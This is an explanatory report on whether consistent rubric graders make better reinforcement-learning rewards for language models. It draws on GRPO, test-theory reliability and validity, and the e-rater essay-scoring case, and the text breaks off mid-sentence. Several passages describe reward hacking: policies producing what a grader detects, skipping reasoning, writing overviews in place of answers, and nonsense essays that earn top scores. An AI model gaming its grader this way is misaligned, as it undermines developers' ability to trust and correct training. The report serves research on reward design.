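# Whether high grader consistency makes rubric-based rewards better training targets for language models

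## What rubric rewards are and what grader consistency means

A rubric reward is a training score for a language model's answers. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the grader, reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula adds up the marks. Training then makes the first model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Many authors call the grader a "judge" or "verifier".

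Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs earn. It has been very effective in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run a set of tests. A free-text medical question usually has no such answer key, and rubric rewards fill this gap. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed rubrics as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks and general ratings of quality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) distinguishes rubrics that supplement an answer key from rubrics that replace a missing one, and treats the second case as more demanding. In both cases the reward is a proxy for quality, and developers hope that training a model to score higher also makes its answers better.

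People who favor rubric rewards often point out that graders using explicit criteria agree with human experts and give consistent scores when they repeat a grading. It is less clear whether that consistency predicts a better trained model, since a reward could also give consistent scores because it measures very little.

### From a rubric to a reward

In one training prompt that Gunjal and colleagues released, the model must work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is a cautious first dose of about 150 mEq. The rubric has seven items, and four of them are enough to show the arithmetic.

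Suppose the policy writes four answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. Answer B does the calculation and recommends 150 mEq but doesn't explain why. Answer C does the calculation, recommends 150 mEq and explains why. Answer D recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but skips the calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
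| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | met | met | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | not met | met | met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | not met | not met | met | met |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 | met | not met | not met | not met |
| Reward | | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The last criterion describes a fault, so its weight is negative and an answer does well by not meeting it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both signs:

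$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The absolute weights in the example add up to 15. Answer A earns only the 5 points for the formula, so its reward is 5/15. Answer B earns 5 + 5 points plus 1 for avoiding the fault, so its reward is 11/15.

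Gunjal and colleagues use a simpler version, the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the sum of the weights. With a negative weight, this formula can give more than full marks; answer C would score 14/13. They avoid this by wording faults positively in training ("the response avoids misinformation") and giving them a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

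### How the reward changes the model

Most of the rubric experiments discussed here train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

1. The current policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
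4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy so that the tokens (word pieces) of answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

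where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. In practice, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, a small constant guards against division by zero when all the rewards are nearly equal. Two further terms in the training objective limit the size of each update and penalize the policy for drifting far from a reference copy. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

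The four bicarbonate answers have a mean reward of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so their advantages are −1.47 for A, +0.21 for B, +1.33 for C and −0.07 for D. Training therefore makes answers like B, which gives the dose without a reason, slightly more likely, and answers like D, which gives the dose with a reason, slightly less likely. B ranks above D because the rubric gives the calculation a weight of 5 and the explanation a weight of 4. A perfectly consistent grader would reproduce this ordering every time, whether or not a doctor would agree with it.

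If all four answers in the group meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward, and the subtraction removes that amount. A criterion therefore contributes to training only if it discriminates, meaning that it distinguishes between the answers the current policy gives.

The division also produces larger advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly vary, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose three answers in a group score 10/15 and the fourth scores 11/15 because the grader didn't find the overcorrection fault in it. The fourth answer gets an advantage of +1.73, more than answer C earned for full marks. Grader consistency matters here because, if that single verdict was a fluke, the policy is pushed strongly toward the fourth answer for no good reason.

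### Three measurements that share a name

"Consistency" in this literature can mean any of three things.

Repeat consistency is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer again. Language models produce text by random sampling, so the verdict can change between runs. A grader that marks a criterion as met in eight runs out of ten will give the same verdict in about 68% of pairs of runs (0.8² + 0.2²).

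Judge–human agreement is how often a grader's verdicts match those of human experts. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI labeled 518 answers by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of graders of four sizes. As grader size increased, mean accuracy rose from 44% (worse than a coin toss) to 68%, 75% and 94%.

Inter-judge agreement is how often different graders give the same verdict on the same answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders with the majority vote of three frontier models from different developers, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the majority on about 93% of criteria in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, matched it on 62% in medicine and was more lenient than the majority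 in nearly all of its disagreements. It gave credit that the majority refused on 37% of all criteria, and refused credit that the majority gave on only 1%.

That last result shows why the three need separate names. A grader that marks criteria as met too readily can do so on every run, so Qwen3-30B-A3B could have excellent repeat consistency and still match the panel poorly. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. But a grader whose verdict on an answer changes between runs cannot reliably match a fixed human label for it. The panel models scored between 79 and 81 against human graders on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. Mahmoud and colleagues put this within the range of agreement among humans, so they treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

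Raw percentages of agreement can flatter a grader, because two raters who both say "met" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For met/not-met verdicts, $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of criteria that each rater marks as met. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

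Suppose a grader and a physician agree on 90 criteria out of 100. If each of them marks half the criteria as met, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks 90 as met, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. Rubric training tends towards the second case, because a policy that improves on its rubric meets more of the criteria. Agreement measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the grader's usefulness later on. Kappa also drops when one verdict is rare, even if the graders are no more careless than before. No single value of kappa counts as good enough in every setting.

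### Why consistency looks like a virtue

This report examines the claim that the more consistently a grader applies a rubric, the better the rubric works as a training target. The reasoning is plausible. A grader asked to rate an answer from 1 to 10 has to decide what matters, and may decide differently each time. A question such as "does the answer contain an apology?" leaves less to the grader's judgment. When grades are more consistent, fewer answers gain an advantage by chance, so training should push the policy in arbitrary directions less often.

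Consistency is seldom the main argument for rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite interpretability, control over what the reward favors, and the ability to revise criteria as the policy changes. These arguments assume that the grader's verdicts are consistent, and the founding papers differ in how thoroughly they tested that assumption.

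Mu and colleagues came closest to building a method around agreement. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and to answer harmless ones. In one experiment, vague instructions had led some human annotators to prefer answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The researchers compared their task to writing rules specific enough that different annotators would reach the same judgment. They broke the chatbot's policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the answer contains judgmental language", and had a grader estimate the probability that each was true. To get the reward, they added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences.

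In human evaluation, the resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. With larger graders, needless refusals became rarer and safety stayed about the same, but the style of proper refusals got worse before it got better. The authors say the method suits behavior that divides into easy-to-judge propositions, and they expect more trouble with a task like writing a good essay.

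Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics with a reference answer in view, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. The best variant of their method beat training on a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini did the grading both in training and on HealthBench, so the GPQA-Diamond gain is more independent evidence.

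In that best variant, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating. The weighted sum of met/not-met marks, to which the argument from consistency applies most directly, came second overall.

The same paper reports "improved consistency" across graders. The researchers trained policies with four different graders, and the resulting scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and from 22.0% to 25.4% with plain ratings. The rubric spread is only slightly smaller, at 2.9 points against 3.4, and the difference depends on the smallest grader, Qwen-7B-Instruct. Without that grader, the plain-rating scores span only half a point, while the rubric scores still span 2.9. The figures do show that rubrics helped the weakest grader, raising its policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. They measure how much results depend on the choice of grader, and don't include repeated grading of the same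 answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether graders prefer a clinician-approved answer to a worsened copy, and rubrics improved accuracy for graders of every size tested. This test is closer to measuring judge–human agreement. However, a language model was instructed to write the worsened copies, so their flaws may differ from the mistakes a policy makes when it is optimized for a reward.

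Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, averaged repeated scores to reduce grader variance. Their checklists contain yes/no questions drawn from the user's instruction. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each question from 0 to 100, 25 times. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, they included its result in the average. They used the scores to pick the better of two answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and has no group mean. Theirs was the only method they tried that improved the starting model on all five of their benchmarks.

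They then varied the number of repeated scores, which changes little besides repeat consistency. Policies trained with 3, 5, 10 or 25 scores per question did about equally well on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and InFoBench. On a third, FollowBench, using fewer than 25 gave less reliable gains, with the clearest losses on constraints about content and situation. The authors conclude that a noisy score may be enough most of the time, and that a more consistent one helps with difficult, ambiguous constraints. Consistency therefore helped, but much less than the argument for it might suggest.

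In their experiments, agreement with people was no better at predicting how well a score works as a training reward. Specialized reward models beat the checklist score in most categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer picks the answer people prefer, but they were generally worse to train on.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on tool-using agents, presents consistency as validation of its rubrics. The authors had GPT-5.1 write rubrics for safe behavior and then checked how stable they were on 200 tasks. Rubrics from five separate runs gave scores that differed by 0.12 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The distance between GPT-5.1's rubrics and a human-revised version was 0.11, smaller than for rubrics by two other models. The authors take these results as support for using the rubrics at scale.

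One difficulty with this is that the measurements concern how rubrics are written rather than how answers are graded. All but one of the scoring rules are fixed program checks, which by design always give the same result for the same answer. The human version began as an edited copy of GPT-5.1's own rubrics, which made GPT-5.1 more likely to resemble it. The comparison also averages the scores of eight attempts at each task before measuring any difference, whereas GRPO learns from the differences among those eight. Two rubrics could give the same average and still rank the attempts in opposite orders.

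Training cut the average risk score on Qwen3-8B from 52.7% to 15.9%. But no run compared stable with unstable rubrics, so the drop cannot be credited to stability. Although the checks were almost entirely mechanical, Loye and colleagues added a penalty for empty reasoning, because the policy might otherwise skip its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

### The rival claim

The opposing claim is that high consistency can indicate a narrow reward. Graders agree much more easily on whether an answer mentions the patient's weight than on whether its advice is sound. If developers favor criteria that are easy to agree on, measured agreement rises, but the reward covers less of what they care about, and the policy learns to produce whatever the grader can detect.

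Viswanathan and colleagues give an example of a grader that was consistent but useless. Without a checklist, it rated two Spanish translations of a short greeting, one correct and the other a jumble of fragments in several languages. Both averaged 100 over 25 ratings. Because the scale ends at 100, the grader must have given practically top marks every time, so its repeat consistency was nearly perfect even though it could not tell a translation from nonsense. With a checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.0. The example supports rubrics but undermines consistency as the explanation for their success, because the checklist helped by enabling the grader to tell good from bad. Checklists also caused a problem in early runs, when the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, and the researchers had to add a general requirement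 to every list.

Telling the two claims apart requires measuring the trained policy with something other than the reward that trained it. Mahmoud and colleagues set up two comparisons to do this. In the first, a reference panel of stronger graders applies the same rubric to the same answers. If the training grader gives credit and the whole panel refuses it, the training grader is at fault. In the second, strong judges say which answer is better overall without seeing the rubric. If judges with the rubric prefer the trained model and judges without it prefer the original, the rubric is missing something, and making the grader more consistent will not fix that. They found this disagreement between judges in their own setting, even with a strong training grader.

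Experiments that swap a weak grader for a strong one are hard to interpret, because a stronger grader is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Cleaner tests change one property at a time. Averaging repeated verdicts makes a grader more consistent without removing its systematic biases. Adding a fixed leniency towards one kind of answer makes the grader wrong in a predictable direction without changing its consistency across repeated gradings. If consistency is what makes a good training target, averaging should produce clearly better policies and leniency should do little harm. If systematic bias matters more, averaging should bring small gains and leniency should do serious damage.

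## What measurement theory says about reliability and validity

Examiners dealt with noisy and biased graders long before language models existed. Their oldest tool, classical test theory, separates noise from bias in a few lines of algebra. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, trace the theory to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on how measurement error weakens correlations.

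### Reliability as a ceiling

The theory treats a score as the sum of two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

$T$ is the average score an answer would get if someone graded it again and again. $E$ is the random amount by which a single grading differs from that average. Textbooks call $T$ the "true score", but Lee and Harris warn against treating it as the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure. It is only the stable part of the score. If a grader always gives long answers an extra point, $T$ includes that point.

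The chance part averages zero and does not correlate with the stable part, so their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Reliability is the stable part's share of the total:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

With a reliability $R$ of 0.95, 95% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between answers and 5% from chance. Researchers can't observe the true score $T$ directly, but they can compute the correlation between two parallel gradings of the same answers, which equals $R$ under the theory's assumptions.

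Measurement specialists now use "validity" broadly, for the soundness of the conclusions people draw from scores. For a reward, a narrower sense is enough: the correlation between the score and the quality $Q$ it stands for. Chance error has no connection with quality, so the covariance of $X$ with $Q$ is the same as the covariance of $T$ with $Q$. Dividing both by the standard deviations of $X$ and $Q$ gives

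$$\rho(X,Q) = \rho(T,Q)\,\sqrt{R}$$

A grader's validity, meaning the correlation between its scores and quality, cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, because even scores free of random error cannot have a correlation with quality above 1. A grader with a reliability of 0.64, for example, can have a validity of at most 0.80. Reliability sets no minimum for validity, because the consistent part of a grader's scores may be unrelated to quality.

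Systematic bias is part of the stable component of a score. Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability, and that any variation in the bias counts as true-score variance, which raises reliability. A bonus for long answers therefore makes a grader look more reliable. If every answer receives the same bonus, neither reliability nor validity changes, and GRPO would remove the bonus when it subtracts the group mean.

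What counts as error depends on what the tester allows to vary between gradings. Lee and Harris say that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose. If the same model grades again with the same prompt, only its sampling noise counts as error. If a different model does the second grading, scoring tendencies peculiar to the first model also count as error, and the reliability of the same scores is lower. A tendency that all the models share counts as stable in both cases.

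Reliability also depends on how much the graded answers differ. Suppose a grader's chance error has a variance of 1. On a mixed batch of good and bad answers, where the stable scores have a variance of 9, reliability is 0.90. On a group of similar answers from one policy to one prompt, the stable scores might have a variance of only 1, and the same grader's reliability drops to 0.50. GRPO learns from comparisons within such groups, so reliability measured on a mixed batch may overstate how reliable the reward is in training.

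For the same reason, reliability differs from repeat consistency. The grader that gave top marks to both Spanish translations gave almost the same scores each time, but those scores had almost no stable variation for a reliability coefficient to measure.

### How much averaging helps

Spearman and William Brown each worked out in 1910 how reliability grows when a test gets longer. The same formula covers the average of $K$ gradings whose chance errors are independent:

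$$R_K = \frac{K R}{1 + (K-1)R}$$

Adding up $K$ gradings multiplies the variance of the stable part by $K^2$, because that part is the same in every grading. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of $K$.

Suppose Grader A is very reliable, but the stable part of its scores correlates only 0.5 with quality, while Grader B is noisy, but the stable part of its scores correlates 0.9 with quality.

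| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one grading | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Stable part's correlation with quality | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Validity of one grading | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Reliability of the average of five gradings | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Validity of the average of five gradings | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Limit of validity with endless gradings | 0.50 | 0.90 |

One grading by B is a better guide to quality than any number of gradings by A. B's reliability would have to fall to about 0.29 before single gradings by the two were equally valid. Someone who chose on reliability alone would pick A and gain almost nothing by averaging its gradings, whereas averaging B's is well worth the cost. The formula therefore supports spending money on consistency only once there is some reason to think the stable part of a grader's scores reflects quality.

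### How higher reliability can lower validity

Averaging doesn't change the stable part, so in this model it cannot make a useful grader worse. Developers can also raise reliability by rewriting or dropping criteria on which graders disagree. These changes do alter the stable part, and they may lower its correlation with quality enough to outweigh the gain in reliability.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger named one version of this the attenuation paradox in 1954. As Engelhard (1993) recounts in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, Harold Gulliksen had noticed it in a 1945 article. Gulliksen advised test makers who wanted high reliability to choose items that correlate strongly and that about half the test takers pass, but he conceded that this advice, taken to its limit, produces a test on which half the people score zero and the other half get full marks. Ledyard Tucker analyzed that limit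 in 1946. If equally difficult items contain no chance error, a person who passes one passes all of them, so the test can only sort people into two groups.

A small calculation, similar to Tucker's model, shows how validity can start to fall as reliability rises. It assumes that ability follows a bell curve and that a person of average ability has a 50% chance of passing each of the test's ten items. Passing an item depends partly on ability and partly on luck, and the test maker can reduce the role of luck.

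| Share of ability in each item | Reliability of the test | Stable part's correlation with ability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sharper items raise validity until reliability reaches about 0.9 and lower it after that, though the ceiling still holds in every row. Validity falls because sharper items remove the luck that had spread people out along the scale, so that someone slightly above average would pass six items and someone well above average nine. A rubric whose criteria all depend on the same threshold would have this fault. It would sort a policy's answers into two sets, with no difference in reward within a set for GRPO to use.

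Test theorists disagreed about how much the paradox mattered. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that the ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong measure because it assumes a straight-line relationship. With a coefficient that allows curves, the paradox occurs in a smaller region but does not vanish. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated the extent of the paradox in real tests. Tucker accepted the result but still considered it safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low, according to Engelhard's other 1993 article, *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*. The table supports them on the size of the effect, since the loss is small until reliability is nearly perfect. Lord proposed judging a test by its power to discriminate for a specified decision about a specified examinee, which is close to asking whether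 a criterion separates the current policy's answers.

A second argument concerns breadth, where the loss can be much larger. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who studied the use of tests in personnel decisions, borrowed the terms "bandwidth" and "fidelity" from communication theory. A tester with limited time can measure one thing precisely or several things roughly, and they argued that the rough, broad test is often more useful.

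Suppose quality consists of four equally important and unrelated aspects, and a test has room for eight questions. A single question measures its aspect with a reliability of 0.50. If all eight questions measure one aspect, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.89. But that aspect correlates only 0.5 with overall quality, so the test's validity, meaning its correlation with overall quality, is 0.47. With two questions on each aspect, reliability drops to 0.67 and validity rises to 0.82. If the criteria that graders apply consistently are concentrated in one aspect, a developer who keeps only those criteria moves from the second design towards the first.

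Helmer Johnson gave older evidence for the mechanism in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, an article from the early decades of this debate. He considered pairs of test forms that were not fully equivalent because each had some content of its own. This mismatch tended to lower the reliability coefficient but not the test's correlations with other traits, so a low coefficient in such cases is weak evidence that the test is bad.

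### Moss's challenge and the replies

The measurement theorist Pamela Moss made a broader challenge in her 1994 article "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", which O'Neill (2024) describes in detail in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*. Moss was concerned with portfolios, collections of a student's work in which the tasks differ from one student to the next. Readers of portfolios may agree too seldom to meet the usual standard for decisions about individuals. Testers can restore agreement by giving every student the same short task, but standardized tasks cannot document some of the intellectual work that testers care about.

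Moss suggested borrowing from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Readers who know the student's situation would examine all the work together, argue from the evidence and reach a decision by consensus or compromise. They would discuss their disagreements, which conventional scoring tries to eliminate by training readers. Moss proposed this for cases where requiring independent readers to agree would exclude valuable evidence, and did not want to abandon reliability altogether.

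Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, argued that whether validity is possible without reliability depends on what "reliability" means. It is possible if reliability means a particular coefficient, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion. People who accept weak evidence uncritically may happen to be right, but Mislevy would not call their conclusions valid. In a later reply that O'Neill quotes, Mislevy added that a wholly unreliable measure would contain only error. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, also blamed much of the controversy on inconsistent definitions of reliability.

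O'Neill argues for keeping the concept of reliability because writing teachers who reject it leave the field open to methods that contradict what they know about writing. She also describes a college placement system that suggests local judgment can be consistent. Teachers decided whether each student belonged in the course they had most recently taught, and their decisions were more reliable than those from conventional scoring with a common scale.

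Reliability puts a ceiling on validity, so scores that consist entirely of chance error cannot correlate with quality. Moss's argument does not require them to. The remaining dispute is over which disagreements to count as error. Two physicians may often disagree about answers because one worries more about toxicity and the other about delay. Their kappa would be low, but their combined judgment could be better than either's alone. This defense of disagreement is weaker for a single automated grader. When its verdict changes between two runs with the same prompt, the change usually doesn't reflect a second expert's reasoning. Moss's warning about standardization applies more readily to rubric-based grading, because rubric writers also choose what to leave out.

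### Automated essay scoring

Testing companies have faced this problem in practice since they began scoring essays by computer. The best-documented case is e-rater, a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), version 2 measured stand-ins for good writing, such as word length, the rarity of the vocabulary, and the number and length of paragraphs. It then added them up with weights chosen to match human readers' scores as closely as possible. Such a program gives the same essay the same score every time.

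Agreement with people was also high. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999), Burstein and Chodorow reported average agreement of about 92%, both between human readers and between readers and e-rater. But many writing tests have counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point, and scores can often be that close by chance. If two readers using a six-point scale each randomly gave 3s to a quarter of essays, 4s to half and 5s to the rest, their scores would be within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, an ETS memorandum from 2000, recommended reporting kappa as well.

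ETS then tested its own program, e-rater, by inviting people to fool it. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software wrote essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low, and human readers scored the same essays. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater was within one point of the readers only 65% of the time.

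E-rater scored essays too high more often than too low. Some essays earned the top mark of 6 by repeating whole paragraphs, or by echoing key phrases from the question without doing the analysis it asked for. Essays with subtle transitions or many literary allusions scored lower than they deserved. NCTE opposes machine scoring, but the study came from e-rater's maker. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater could score essays inaccurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

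In work that NCTE also describes, the same researchers separately checked e-rater's validity on essays that weren't written to trick it. They compared e-rater's scores and expert readers' scores with outside signs of writing ability, including students' grades in writing-intensive courses and their reports of their own accomplishments. Both sets of scores correlated weakly with these signs, but the experts' scores correlated better. So e-rater was somewhat less valid than the experts on these essays, in addition to being much less trustworthy on essays written to trick it.

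In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. They based its design largely on published descriptions of e-rater's features. Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All 38 scored between 4 and 6, and 16 of them scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000.

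ETS later added checks for such essays. Newer versions of e-rater flag repetitive text and send it to human raters, according to a 2014 summary by Powers, Burstein and colleagues. In 2018 ETS researchers reported a check that catches BABEL essays specifically. Perelman points out that the revised program still gave moderate to high scores to the nonsense it flagged. On one set, probably from a test of English as a foreign language, nearly every essay received a 5, so the scoring itself was still insensitive to meaning.

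Students can't run BABEL in an exam hall, so the experiment shows that this kind of exploitation is possible, not that it is common. An ETS study from the same year found only a modest gain when researchers replaced 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones. But there are signs of milder exploitation. On one GRE essay task, e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested coaching schools might be part of the reason, since their students memorize long, well-structured passages that a human reader recognizes as somewhat off topic.

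In terms of the ceiling formula, e-rater's reliability stayed the same, but the correlation between the stable part of its scores and essay quality changed. Length and rare words tend to accompany good writing in essays that students write to impress a human reader, but not necessarily in essays that people write to get a high score from the program. A policy in training is like the people writing for the program, so a grader that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may not agree with them on the answers the policy learns to write.

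### Where the theory misleads about language-model graders

Researchers have begun to apply statistics from test theory to language-model judges, but some of these statistics describe the judge less well than they appear to. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested a judge on answers for which the right verdicts were known in advance. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Every answer included a random subset of the claims, and similar but wrong sentences often replaced the missing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged whether each claim was present, and its output was usable for 180 answers.

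The first statistic was KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson introduced in 1937 for tests made of yes-or-no items:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s_X^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass item $j$, and $s_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that pass one item tend to pass the others. It is attractive because it can be computed from one round of grading, without correct labels.

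KR-20 was 0.522 when computed from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 when computed from the correct verdicts, which contain no grading error. The 0.52 therefore reflects how Zhu put the answers together, not how reliable the judge was. The claims within a checklist were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.098, so even a perfect grader would get a middling KR-20. The broad eight-question test described above has the same problem, since its KR-20 would be only 0.38 even though it is by far the more valid design.

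Zhu's simulations confirm that KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers vary in completeness. With the judge's error rate fixed at the measured 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when all answers were about equally complete to 0.68 when they varied widely. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% but the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed, going from 0.45 to 0.46.

The judge's errors also violated the assumption that errors are independent. It marked 10.4% of absent claims as present but only 0.1% of present claims as absent, and three of the 13 questions with usable output accounted for 46 of its 85 errors. Errors that cluster within an answer look like a real difference between answers. When Zhu distributed errors at random at the same rates, KR-20 averaged 0.47, so the clustering had raised the judge's apparent reliability.

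The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. One is a dependability index, a ratio based on squared distances from the pass mark. The other, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance variation in which claims were sampled as error. Across four pass marks, the judge made the right decision for 90% to 96% of answers. The dependability index for a perfect grader was only 0.54 to 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85. These statistics can therefore underrate a good grader, while clustered errors can hide a grader's bias.

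Much of this would also apply to a single human examiner, but repeated grading poses a problem more specific to language models. In an earlier pilot by Zhu with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores on two runs, which makes test–retest reliability 1.00 whether or not the scores are right. When scores do change between runs with a fixed prompt, the change measures the randomness of the model's sampling. The Spearman–Brown formula then describes only how fast that randomness averages out.

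Zhu recommends comparing the judge's decisions with correct labels and reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately for each criterion. Without labels, researchers can at least reword the grading instruction and measure how much the scores change. In a simulation of a judge that always gives the same scores for a given wording, rewording the instruction gave an average dependability of 0.87, whereas repeating the same wording would have given 1.00. Three wordings were too few for a precise estimate, and most single simulated studies fell between 0.67 and 0.99.

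Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, take a similar approach. They alter the judge's prompt with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and compare the judge with people only if it passes their consistency tests. The ceiling justifies that order, since a judge dominated by chance error cannot agree well with anyone. But they also interpret a reliability coefficient below 0.7 as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient, too, falls when the answers are alike. The same judge could therefore score below 0.7 on a policy's closely matched answers and above it on a more varied set.

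Zhu's evidence comes from one judge and 13 usable questions. The checklist claims appeared word for word in the answers, so the task was closer to finding sentences than to judging quality. The error rate is therefore probably lower than a realistic rubric would produce. The argument about KR-20 does not depend on that rate, because the coefficient has no term for the grader.

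## How random and systematic grading errors act on a policy in training

Test theory describes scores on a fixed set of answers. In training, however, the policy moves towards whatever scored well and writes new answers, which the grader then scores. Because of this loop, two graders that initially make the same number of mistakes can train very different policies.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A random error is equally likely for all answers that deserve the same verdict. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword or a format.

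### Two graders with the same error rate

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a medical prompt are sound. Half of the sound answers and half of the unsound ones end with a confident summary. Two graders each pass every sound answer and half of the unsound ones. One grader is noisy and picks at random which unsound answers to pass. The other is biased and passes the unsound answers that end with a confident summary and fails the rest.

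| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Average reward, noisy grader | Average reward, biased grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with summary | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Sound, no summary | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Unsound, with summary | 25% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unsound, no summary | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |

Both graders pass half of the unsound answers in this set and fail none of the sound ones, and their verdicts have the same correlation with soundness, 0.58. When grading the same answer twice, the biased grader always gives the same verdict, while the noisy one does so only 75% of the time.

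Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its average update is

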